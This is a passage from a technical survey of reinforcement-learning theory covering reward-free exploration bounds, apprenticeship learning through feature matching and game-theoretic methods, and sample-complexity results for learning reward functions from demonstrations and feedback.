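Zhang and colleagues gave an upper bound of log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes, but Wu and colleagues found an error in the proof. Repairing the proof requires covering all value vectors, which brings back the second factor of S. Wu and colleagues recover the dependence on log N with their own algorithm, which has a bound of log(N)·H⁴SA/ε². In practice, log N is usually much smaller than S. If the tasks are to reach each of 100 states at each of 20 steps, then N is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.6. For the logarithm to reach 100, the list would need about 10⁴³ reward functions.

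Zhang and colleagues also tried to cover all reward functions by dividing them into small cells and treating each cell as one task. The logarithm of the number of cells is proportional to HSA, which is 20,000 in the example. Covering the value vectors instead gives a logarithm proportional to S, which is only 100. Value vectors need fewer cells because many different reward functions give the next states the same values, and the agent needs to account for each value vector only once.

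### Estimating the rewards as well

So far, the planner has received each reward function exactly. Zhang and colleagues also consider a harder problem, task-agnostic exploration, in which the planner sees only a noisy sample of the reward for each recorded step. A recommendation system, for example, records clicks and viewing times but not their true averages. They prove that every algorithm for this problem needs at least on the order of log(N)·H²SA/ε² episodes, so no finite number of episodes is enough for every N.

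In the proof, the agent already knows the transitions. Every action leads to each state with the same probability, so the agent has no influence over where it goes. It only has to find the best action for each state and step, which is a separate bandit problem for each pair. In any one task, the noise may make an inferior action look better than the best one, and this is more likely to happen in at least one task when there are more of them.

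Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With 100 samples of each, the worse action looks better about 8% of the time, so the agent would choose wrongly in about 80 of 1,000 independent tasks. To have a 95% chance of choosing correctly in every task, it needs about 130 samples of each action in each task if there is one task, 740 if there are a thousand and 1,390 if there are a million.

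With a single task, estimating the rewards requires few samples beyond those needed to learn the transitions, because each step has only SA average rewards but about S²A transition probabilities. N tasks have NSA average rewards, which outnumber the transition probabilities once N exceeds S. A very large reward class is therefore easier to handle when the designer can write down each reward function exactly, since one accurate estimate of the transitions then works for all of them. If the agent must infer each reward function from noisy samples, even perfect knowledge of the transitions is not enough.

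### Reward classes of low dimension

A reward class can be infinite and still much simpler than the class of all reward functions. Wu and colleagues consider an agent with d known objectives, such as speed and comfort in a self-driving car. Each passenger's preference is a list of d non-negative weights that add up to one, and the reward is the weighted sum of the objectives. The agent explores without knowing the weights, which they call preference-free exploration, and must then plan well for any passenger.

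For an environment whose transitions are the same at every step, they prove that about min{d, S}·H³SA/ε² episodes are enough. They also prove a lower bound of order min{d, S}·H²SA/ε², which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor of H. For the lower bound, they compress the construction of Jin and colleagues into d dimensions using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that points can be mapped into a lower-dimensional space while nearly preserving the distances between them.

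The upper bound comes from covering the weights instead of the value vectors. If two lists of weights differ by a total of x, the optimal values under them differ by at most Hx. A set of at most (3H/η)^d lists of weights is therefore enough to approximate every optimal value function in the class to within η. The logarithm of this set's size is proportional to d instead of S. If d is larger than S, one can cover the value vectors as before, which is why the bound contains a minimum.

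A complication is that the planner uses estimated values V̂, which depend on the data and may not belong to this small family. Wu and colleagues split the prediction error into two parts:

(P̂ − P)V̂ = (P̂ − P)V* + (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V*),

where V* is the true optimal value function for the given weights. The first part involves only members of the small family. The second is a product of two errors, both of which shrink as the agent gathers data, so even a crude bound on it adds only a lower-order term.

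The amount of exploration needed for d objectives is proportional to d, while for a list of d separate reward functions it is only about log d. Objectives require more because the agent must also plan for every weighted sum of them. Suppose one objective assigns 1, 0.6 and 0 to three options and another assigns 0, 0.6 and 1. The middle option is best for a passenger who weights the two equally, but it is not best under either objective alone. Finding a good policy for each objective separately is therefore not enough. For a fixed policy, however, the earlier result about corners means that checking the d objectives is enough to find the worst-case regret.

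Wu and colleagues note that their results also hold for ways of combining the objectives other than a weighted sum, provided that the reward stays bounded and changes only gradually with the weights. If a designer revises the reward function after seeing the agent's behaviour and changes only d weights, the guarantee covers every such revision, including those based on the data.

The agent can also learn while serving passengers. It sees the weights at the start of each episode, and an opponent may choose them. Wu and colleagues prove that its total regret over K episodes grows as √(min{d, S}·H²SAK), even though they measure it against the best policy for each passenger. They also simulated an environment with 20 states, five actions and 15 objectives. Over 5,000 episodes with random weights, the best fixed policy's regret grew linearly, while their algorithm's regret grew more slowly.

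### The bounds in numbers

The table compares three reward classes for S = 100, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, in an environment whose transitions are the same at every step. Since values can be as high as 20, ε = 1 allows a regret of 5% of the maximum. The figures include only the leading terms, without constants or logarithms. The sufficient numbers are for Wu and colleagues' algorithm.

| Reward class | Sufficient episodes | In the example | Necessary episodes | In the example |
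|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function, or a short list | H³SA/ε² | 8 million | H²SA/ε² | 0.4 million |
| Weighted sums of d = 5 objectives | dH³SA/ε² | 40 million | dH²SA/ε² | 2 million |
| All reward functions with values from 0 to 1 | H³S²A/ε² | 800 million | H²S²A/ε² | 40 million |

In both columns, the requirement rises by a factor of 5 from the first class to the second and by a factor of 20 from the second to the third. The comparison is less clear if one uses the best algorithm for each class. Ridel and Cohen report that an earlier algorithm for unchanging transitions can cover all reward functions with about H²S²A/ε² episodes, or 40 million in the example, the same as the figure for five objectives. The published bounds therefore show a saving only if d is less than S/H, which is 5 here. Removing the extra factor of H from the bound of Wu and colleagues would give a saving whenever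 d is less than S.

If the transitions can differ from step to step, the figure of 8 million matches the leading term of the best bound for short lists, and 800 million matches that of the best bound for all reward functions. The figure for five objectives would rise 20-fold, also to 800 million, assuming that changing transitions multiply the bound by H, as they do in the other results of Wu and colleagues.

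Lower-order terms also matter at this level of accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's bound includes the term H⁴S²A/ε, which is 16 billion for ε = 1, more than any figure in the table. For a short list, their leading term exceeds it only when ε is below about 0.0005. In the earlier bound of Li and colleagues, the lower-order term is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, and the leading term is larger only when ε is below about 10⁻¹³. The figures of 8, 40 and 800 million therefore show how the requirements compare as ε shrinks, not how long a real agent would have to explore.

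### Environments with too many states to list

All of these bounds grow with S, so they are of little use if the environment has billions of states. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) give a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume that the agent can compute a list φ(s, a) of d numbers, called features, for every state-action pair, and that the transitions and rewards are linear in these features. Such an environment is called a linear MDP.

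For example, suppose there are two basic distributions over next states, and driving from the depot has features 0.7 and 0.3. The next state then comes from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. If the average value of the next state is 10 under the first distribution and 5 under the second, the average after driving is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Once the agent knows these two averages, it can predict the average value of the next state for every state-action pair, however many states there are.

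The agent explores by seeking out combinations of features that it has rarely tried. For each step, it keeps a matrix Λ, equal to the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the pairs it has tried at that step, and it measures its uncertainty about a pair by √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If each pair has its own feature, this equals 1/√(1 + n) after n tries of that pair, much like the count-based bonuses described above. The algorithm uses a scaled version of this uncertainty as an artificial reward, so the agent plans routes to unfamiliar combinations.

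Wang and colleagues prove that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough for every reward function that is linear in the features. With d = 5, H = 20 and ε = 1, this is 8 billion episodes for any number of states. With ten actions, the bound H³S²A/ε² exceeds this once there are more than about 316 states. But if every state-action pair needs its own feature, d equals SA, and the linear bound is far worse than the others. The guarantee also doesn't cover reward functions that are not linear in the features.

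The assumption about transitions is hard to relax. Wang and colleagues prove that if only the optimal value of each state-action pair is linear in the features, any algorithm may need an exponential number of samples to explore without rewards, even if the transitions are deterministic. An agent that sees its rewards while it explores needs only a polynomial number in the same deterministic environments. Features that predict optimal values are useful to an agent that knows its goal, but they may not help it predict where its actions lead.

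Wang and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough in deterministic environments, even without rewards, if the agent has a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. An agent without a simulator therefore needs exponentially many samples because it can try an action only in states it has reached.

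## Matching an expert under every reward function in a class

The planner in the previous section eventually receives an exact reward function. Often nobody can write one down, but someone can perform the task well. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They drive competently but do not believe they could state how to weigh a safe following distance against speed or a preferred lane. An agent can instead learn from an expert's demonstrations, an approach called apprenticeship learning.

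The guarantee then bounds the imitation gap, V(π_E, r) − V(π, r), between the expert's policy π_E and the agent's policy π for every reward function r in the class R. The agent's regret is this gap plus the expert's own regret, so an agent with a small gap is nearly optimal only if the expert is.

### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 and w is the list of unknown weights. For a car, one feature might be 1 in the right lane and another 1 during a collision. A policy's feature expectations, F_π, are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Value is linear in the rewards, so V(π, r) = w · F_π.

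Suppose that F_π is within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's feature expectations, F_E. Then for every weight vector w of length at most 1,

|V(π_E, r) − V(π, r)| = |w · (F_E − F_π)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖F_E − F_π‖ ≤ ε.

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The proof holds for all weights in the ball, so the agent doesn't need to find the true weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) justifies the method in the same way.

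Finding the true rewards can be impossible even when imitation is easy. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches a person learn which action is best. If there is only one state, an observer who copies the person's previous action has total regret at most 1 more than the bound on the person's total regret. But if the observer knows only that the person's average regret tends to zero, no algorithm can guarantee that the average error of its reward estimates also tends to zero.

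### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm assumes that the agent can compute an optimal policy for any given weights:

1. Start a list with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the optimal policy for these weights to the list and return to step 2.

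The agent then randomises among the listed policies so that its feature expectations are as close as possible to the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the reward function in step 2 to a classifier, because its role is to distinguish the expert from the policies found so far.

Consider a one-step problem with two features. Option X has features (1, 0.2), Y has (0.2, 1) and Z has (0, 0). The expert picks each a third of the time, so F_E is (0.4, 0.4). If the list starts with Z, step 2 gives weights of 0.71 and 0.71 and a margin of 0.57. X and Y are equally good under these weights, so suppose the algorithm adds X. The next weights are −0.20 and 0.98, with a margin of 0.31, and the algorithm adds Y. The agent can now match F_E by choosing each option a third of the time, so the margin is zero. If the true weights are −0.6 and −0.4, which are far from the weights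 in either round, the agent and the expert both earn −0.4.

In practice, the agent estimates F_E from m recorded demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The factor k arises because a Euclidean distance can be √k times the largest error in any one feature. To keep the distance below ε/2, each total must be accurate to within ε/(2√k), which takes k times as many samples as an accuracy of ε/2.

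The number of rounds is at most of order k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(k/(ε(1 − γ))), because each round shrinks the distance to the expert by a factor of at least √(1 + (1 − γ)²ε²/k). The paper's lemma has k² instead of k in this factor, which would give a weaker bound, but the proof of the theorem uses the correct k.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with one feature for each of 64 square regions. For k = 64, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 10, which is 10% of the maximum value, the bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment, the agent came close to the expert's performance with a few demonstrations, far fewer than it needed when it copied the expert's action in each state.

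They also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, so the algorithm imitated bad driving too.

### A game between a policy and a reward function

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that an agent that matches a poor expert does almost as badly as the expert. They assume the designer knows whether each feature helps or hurts and has defined the features so that more of each is better. The weights are then non-negative and sum to one, so the set of possible weight vectors is a probability simplex. Each feature can take values between −1 and 1.

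One player chooses the agent's policy, and the other chooses the weights to make the agent look as bad as possible next to the expert. The value of this game is

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (F_π − F_E).

The best margin over the expert that the agent can guarantee is never negative, because the agent can copy the expert, and it can be positive. In the two-feature example, choosing X half the time and Y the other half gives feature totals of (0.6, 0.6), which beats the expert by 0.2 under all weights in the simplex. No policy guarantees more, because no option's two features add up to more than 1.2.

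The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is too many to list. Syed and Schapire therefore use multiplicative weights, a method for playing large games repeatedly:

1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the agent's total for that feature exceeds the expert's. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
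4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then pick one of the T policies at random.

In the example, suppose the first policy is X. It is 0.6 ahead of the expert on the first feature and 0.2 behind on the second, so weight moves to the second feature and the next policy is Y. Over many rounds, X and Y are each chosen about half the time.

Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's value is at least V(π_E, r) + v* − ε if

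m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) and T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²),

where ε′ = ε/3 if there are no other sources of error. The constant 9/2 in the bound on T looks too small. The algorithm multiplies the payoffs by (1 − γ)/4 to fit them into an interval of length 1, and carrying the 4 through the standard bound for multiplicative weights gives 72 instead. The number of rounds still grows only as ln k.

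### Why the shape of the class matters

For the values of γ, δ and ε above, going from 64 to 1,000 features raises Abbeel and Ng's requirement from about 100,000 demonstrations to 2.1 million, but Syed and Schapire's only from about 14,000 to 19,000. The dimension of the reward class, which the exploration bounds in the previous section depended on, does not alone explain this difference, since a ball of weight vectors has dimension k and the simplex k − 1.

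The simplex has only k corners, each with all the weight on one feature. Like regret, the gap is largest at a corner, so the agent only needs each feature total to be accurate on its own. In the ball, an opponent can choose weights that combine many small errors. If there are 100 features and each total is off by 0.01, the error is at most 0.01 for weights in the simplex. But the ball also contains the vector whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, with signs chosen to match the errors, and this vector gives an error of 0.1. Removing this tenfold difference takes 100 times as much data.

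The logarithmic dependence on k holds even when the signs of the weights are unknown. Syed and Schapire point out that one can add a negated copy of every feature, plus one feature that is always zero. The simplex over these 2k + 1 features covers every weight vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For k = 64, the extra features raise the logarithm only from 4.2 to 4.9. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights satisfy the same limit, although their algorithm guards against every weight vector in the Euclidean ball. Syed and Schapire believe that their smaller number of demonstrations is also enough for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

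Even for the ball, the factor k is sometimes avoidable. It arises because a vector of k features between 0 and 1 can have length √k. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a version of Bernstein's inequality for vectors whose bound depends on the vectors' length and variance but not their dimension. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, only one of the 64 features is nonzero at a time, so φ(s) always has length 1. By this inequality, the number of demonstrations needed there does not grow with k.

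### When the agent can beat the expert

If R contains −r whenever it contains r, an agent that beats the expert under r does worse than the expert by the same amount under −r, so the best guaranteed gain over the expert is zero. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note this in *Of Moments and Matching*. In the two-feature example, the equal mixture of X and Y does 0.28 worse than the expert if both weights are −0.71.

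Knowing the signs made a large difference in Syed and Schapire's driving simulator. One expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced these figures, while the multiplicative-weights method drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. It did equally well without any expert by looking for the maximin policy, because the features already encoded that collisions and departures were bad.

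If the assumed sign of a feature's weight is wrong, the agent can do worse than the expert. If both true weights in the example are −0.5, the equal mixture of X and Y does 0.2 worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire therefore recommend including both a feature and its negation when its sign is uncertain, but this can remove the guaranteed gain. Suppose that only the second feature's sign is unknown. All the weight might be on that feature, so v* is zero. Choosing X 75% of the time and Y otherwise gives totals of (0.8, 0.4), which is never worse than the expert and is better whenever the first feature has any weight. But under the maximin criterion, this policy scores no higher than copying the expert.

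Under some assumptions about the expert, an agent can also do better than copying it. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the expert is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. An agent that learns enough about the rewards can avoid these mistakes and earn more than the expert. The agent needs a prior over reward functions and a correct model of the expert's errors.

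### Distances defined by a reward class

Feature matching is a special case of a bound that holds for any reward class. If the true reward function is in R, the imitation gap is at most

D_R(μ_E, μ_π) = sup over r ∈ R of ⟨μ_E − μ_π, r⟩,

where μ_E and μ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the agent. Statisticians call this kind of distance an integral probability metric. Adding reward functions to R can only increase the supremum, so a larger class demands closer imitation. The table shows what the agent has to match for four classes, and the distance in the example if it picks X and Y half the time each.

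| Reward class | What the distance measures | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the simplex | Largest shortfall in a feature total | −0.2 |
| Weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 | Largest difference in a feature total | 0.2 |
| Weights in the Euclidean ball | Euclidean distance between feature totals | 0.28 |
| All reward functions with values from 0 to 1 | Half the sum of absolute differences between occupancy measures | 0.33 |

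The first row is not a true distance, because it is negative when the agent is sure to beat the expert. In the last row, the distance is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical. The agent then has to choose Z a third of the time, although Z has no features, because the reward function might give reward only for Z.

With recorded demonstrations, the agent can minimise its distance to the estimated occupancy measure μ̂_E. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the resulting gap is at most twice the largest sampling error, sup over r ∈ R of |⟨μ̂_E − μ_E, r⟩|. The expert need not be optimal for any reward function in R. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contrast this approach with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. Behavioural cloning can protect against any bounded reward function, but only if its policy class contains a good approximation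 of the expert.

Larger classes also make the sampling error harder to control. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) covers every reward function with values between 0 and 1 and requires the whole distribution of total reward to match, not only its average. Its proof divides the class into small cells, as Zhang and colleagues did for exploration, so the logarithm of the number of cells is again proportional to SAH. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) allows classes that are not linear in known features and measures their size by the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member.

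### The cost of seeing where the agent goes

Computing D_R requires knowing which states the agent's policy reaches. Methods such as behavioural cloning avoid this requirement by comparing actions only in states that the expert visited, but the gap between their performance and the expert's can grow much faster with the number of steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the average mismatch per step is ε, the gap over T steps is at most 2εT for methods that match rewards and 2εT² for methods that compare actions offline, and that neither rate can be improved in general.

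One of their examples is an environment where a single wrong action sends the agent over a cliff for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent makes this mistake at the first step with probability 0.1. Averaged over the states in the expert's demonstrations, the mismatch is only 0.001 per step, because the expert never falls and the agent errs in just one state. But the agent loses about 100 points with probability 0.1, or 10 on average. A method that runs the agent's policy would detect the time it spends at the bottom of the cliff.

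The better bound can require much more computation. In a tree with four actions at each of 20 steps, an agent that matches rewards may have to search about 10¹² paths, while an agent that compares actions along the expert's path considers only 80 actions.

If the transitions are unknown, the agent must also learn them. Syed and Schapire sketch a method that uses only the expert's demonstrations, but the number required grows as S³A/ε³. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, let the agent explore a linear MDP while an opponent changes the reward function after each episode. Their algorithm has low total regret against any fixed policy, including the expert's. If the opponent keeps choosing reward functions that favour the expert, low regret implies a small imitation gap under every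 reward function in the class.

Even with a small reward class, an agent can need a lot of data to learn the transitions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs problems in which R contains only one reward function, so the agent knows it exactly. The agent still needs data from each of many rarely visited states, because the right action differs from state to state.

### Minimax regret over rewards that fit the demonstrations

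Demonstrations can also shrink the reward class. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward function inferred from demonstrations may fit them well and still fail to capture the purpose of the task. They therefore keep every reward function under which the best policy beats the demonstrations by at most a chosen margin. The agent then minimises its worst-case regret over this set.

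If the expert in the running example always picks B, its regrets under r1, r2 and r3 are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. With a margin of zero, only r3 remains and the agent also picks B. A margin of 0.2 adds r2, and the minimax-regret policy picks B 91% of the time and C otherwise, with a worst-case regret of 0.09. A margin of 0.5 adds r1, which restores the full class, and the minimax-regret policy then picks A a third of the time, although the expert never does.

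Zhou and Li warn against letting the set grow to include all reward functions, because no policy does well under every one of them. They suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to the results. They also prove that the learned policy is acceptable for the task under certain conditions. For example, some reward functions in the set must rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, and some policy close to the demonstrations must have low regret under every reward function in the set. A designer who doesn't know the true reward function cannot easily check these conditions.

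In maze tasks with ten demonstrations, their method learned good policies from fewer samples than standard adversarial imitation methods. With a single demonstration, it still had an advantage over one of them. It also did better when the agent was in a different maze from the expert's. These experiments used neural networks to search for the worst reward function, so the results have no proven minimax guarantee.

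### Missing features

Feature-based guarantees all assume that the designer has listed the right features. If the list for a self-driving car omits cyclists, an agent could match the expert's speed, lane choices and collisions with cars while hitting cyclists that the expert avoided.

Abbeel and Ng reply that performance degrades gradually. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most ρ in every state, each policy's value changes by at most ρ/(1 − γ). The gap therefore grows by at most 2ρ/(1 − γ), the same term that appears in Syed and Schapire's bound. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds at most 2 to the gap, on a scale of 100. An error of 0.5 can add 100, which leaves no guarantee. The reply is therefore convincing for small omissions, but not for one as large as leaving out cyclists.

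The designer can also add more features, which requires little extra data if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng note that one feature for every state-action pair can represent any reward function. But a reward function that assigns 1 to each of 1,000 pairs has weights that add up to 1,000, so it must be divided by 1,000 to meet the limit. The bound on the gap under the original function is therefore 1,000 times as large.

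Adding features doesn't help if the agent can't observe them. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), the expert acts on information hidden from the agent, so the agent can't compute features that depend on it. For example, a driver may brake when they hear a siren that the car's sensors don't record. An agent that matches only the driver's total braking could still brake at the wrong times.

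## Learning the reward function from feedback

Feature matching requires a list of features, which is often unavailable. The agent may instead get feedback: examples of correct answers, labels that mark answers as good or bad, or rewards for its own choices. It has to learn enough about the true reward function to choose well in cases the feedback doesn't cover. How much feedback it needs depends on the complexity of the reward class R, and the right measure of complexity depends on the kind of feedback.

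Most of the results concern one-step problems, where the agent sees a question x, gives an answer y and receives reward r(x, y). A language model fits this description if we treat its whole reply as a single action.

### The number of reward functions

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees m questions, each with one correct answer from an expert. A question, such as a mathematics problem, may have millions of other correct answers, and the agent only has to give one correct answer. The agent knows a finite class R that contains the true reward function but never observes a reward.

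The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate policy that gives the expert's answers the highest probability. Developers use it to fine-tune language models on example answers. It works well if the expert's policy belongs to a small class Π of candidates, because the error then shrinks as log|Π|/m. But even a small reward class can allow a large class of expert policies, because the expert may choose among the correct answers in any way.

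Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail with only two reward functions. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict reward function accepts only 0, and a lenient one accepts both. Suppose also that the strict one is true. The expert then always answers 0, which is consistent with the lenient one too. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others is a candidate because it is optimal under the lenient reward function, and maximum likelihood can select it because no policy gives the data a higher likelihood. If nearly all future questions are new, this policy is almost always wrong. The agent could instead have answered 0 every time, which is correct under both reward functions.

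This example shows only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails. A training method that favours simple policies might still find the one that always answers 0. A natural repair is to allow only one policy per reward function, which picks uniformly among the answers that are correct under that function. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the maximum-likelihood policy is unique. Suppose the only question has 20 possible answers. Answers 1 to 10 are correct under one reward function, while answer 1 and answers 11 to 20 are correct under the true one. If the expert always gives answer 1, each demonstration has probability 1/10 under the false reward function's policy and 1/11 under the true one's. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false one's policy, which is right 10% of the time, and more demonstrations only widen the gap in likelihood.

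Another approach is to discard every reward function that one of the expert's answers fails to satisfy, then choose the answer that satisfies the most remaining reward functions. This eventually works, but it can take about |R| examples. Suppose that R has 100 members and that, at every question, answer a satisfies all the remaining reward functions except the true one, while the expert's answer b satisfies all except two false ones. The agent wrongly chooses a because it satisfies one more reward function than b, and the expert's answer then eliminates only two reward functions. The agent makes 49 mistakes this way.

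Joshi and colleagues reduce the number of mistakes to at most log₂|R| with a version of multiplicative weights:

1. Give every reward function a weight of 1.
2. Answer each question with the answer whose supporters (the reward functions that accept it) have the largest total weight.
3. When the expert's answer arrives, set the weight of every reward function that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward function that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the agent's.

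The total weight never grows, because the agent's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, and so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The true reward function never loses weight, and its weight doubles whenever the agent makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. The agent never finds out which of its answers were mistakes. In the example with 100 reward functions, it makes at most two mistakes.

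To answer new questions, the agent picks one of the m stages of this process at random and answers as it would have at that stage. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ))/m.

This holds for every reward function in R that is consistent with all the expert's answers, so it holds whichever of them is true. With δ = 0.05 and an error rate of 5%, about 5,300 examples are enough for a million reward functions, and only about 9,700 for a trillion.

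The bound is much less useful for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues suggest letting R be the set of reward functions that one network can represent with different parameters. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 reward functions, so the bound requires about 7 billion examples.

If the expert is imperfect, the algorithm lowers the weights of reward functions that disagree with the expert without setting them to zero. The agent's shortfall relative to the expert is then of order √(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m, where Δ bounds the expert's regret. Treating each reward function as a feature adapts Syed and Schapire's method to this problem, but gives a bound of order √(log|R|/m) even for a perfect expert.

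### Returning several answers

Some systems return k answers and succeed if the best one is good. For example, a programmer can run several programs against a test and keep one that passes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) examines how much returning several answers helps an agent that learns from an imperfect expert.

Increasing the number of answers an agent may return from one to two brings the largest gain. Suppose that one of two answers earns 1 and the other earns 0, and that the expert gives the better one 52% of the time. To come within 1 percentage point of the expert, an agent that may return only one answer has to learn which is better, because guessing succeeds only 50% of the time. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. An agent that may return two answers can return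 both, so it needs no demonstrations.

For any k of at least 2, the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², however poor the expert is. Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm picks its k answers one at a time. Each time, it chooses the answer that satisfies the largest total weight of reward functions not satisfied by earlier picks. For yes-or-no rewards, it then multiplies the weights of reward functions that only the expert satisfied by 1 + k/4, and the weights of those that only the agent satisfied by 3/4.

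Larger values of k can help further, but this depends on the order of the quantifiers. If the guarantee has to hold with probability 1 − δ for each reward function separately, the number of demonstrations is of order

(1/ε)(log|R|/log k + log(1/δ)).

If one learned policy has to match the expert under every reward function in R at once, the number is of order (1/ε)(log|R| + log(1/δ)), where log|R| is no longer divided by log k. The algorithm is the same in both cases. With a million reward functions, ten answers and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 9 with the division and about 17 without it. Chakraborty and Ma prove that losing the division is unavoidable when ε is small compared with both 1/k and the expert's allowed regret.

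The exception is when the expert is optimal under every reward function in R, in which case the agent needs no demonstrations to match it under all of them. Each question then has an answer that is best under every reward function, and the agent can find it by maximising the sum of the rewards.

### The eluder dimension

The logarithm of |R| is infinite for any infinite class of reward functions, even one as simple as all weighted sums of two features. It also doesn't reflect how hard it is to learn by trial and error, where the agent sees rewards only for the options it tries. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this case.

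The definition starts with a notion of dependence. An option a is ε-dependent on the earlier options a₁, …, aₙ if any two reward functions r and r′ in R with

√(Σ (r(aᵢ) − r′(aᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy |r(a) − r′(a)| ≤ ε. In other words, reward functions that nearly agree on the earlier options must nearly agree on a. Otherwise, a is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence of options in which each one is ε′-independent of all the options before it, for some fixed ε′ of at least ε. It counts how many times an option's reward can elude an agent that tries to predict it from the options it has already tried.

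Suppose that rewards are weighted sums of two features, and that options X, Y and Z have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.3). If X earns 0.5 and Y earns 0.2, the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, so Z must earn 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. The agent can calculate the reward of every other option in the same way, even if there are millions. With d features, the dimension is at most d if agreement must be exact, and of order d log(1/ε) with a tolerance of ε.

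Russo and Van Roy prove that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling over T rounds is at most of order √(D_E · D_K · T), up to logarithmic factors. Here D_E is the eluder dimension at accuracy 1/T, and D_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, which measures the richness of R in the same way as the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension in Kosoy's bound.

The proof uses the set of reward functions that still fit the data. The expected loss in a round is at most about the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that these functions assign to the chosen option. If the gap is large, the option is mostly independent of the earlier ones, so the agent learns a lot by trying it. The eluder dimension limits how often the gap can be large. The Kolmogorov dimension is also needed because noisy rewards leave more functions plausible when the class is richer.

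In the linear case both dimensions are about d, and the bound becomes d√T log T, which no algorithm can improve by more than a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 options, five features and 10,000 rounds, the linear bound is about 4,600, ignoring constants. Russo and Van Roy's bound for K options, which assumes no relationship between them, grows as √(KT log T). Here that is about 30,000, which is useless because regret can't exceed 10,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If only a few of the weights are nonzero, a version of posterior sampling with a suitable prior has a smaller bound. With two nonzero weights out of 100, the factor d = 100 falls to about √(2 × 100) = 14.

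These bounds on Bayesian regret hold for every prior on R. So where the theorem about the least favourable prior extends to learning procedures, some procedure has worst-case regret within the same bound.

### The alignment dimension

Developers often improve a language model's answers by sampling several responses and selecting one, without retraining the model. This method is known as inference-time alignment. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which reward classes allow an agent to learn to make this selection.

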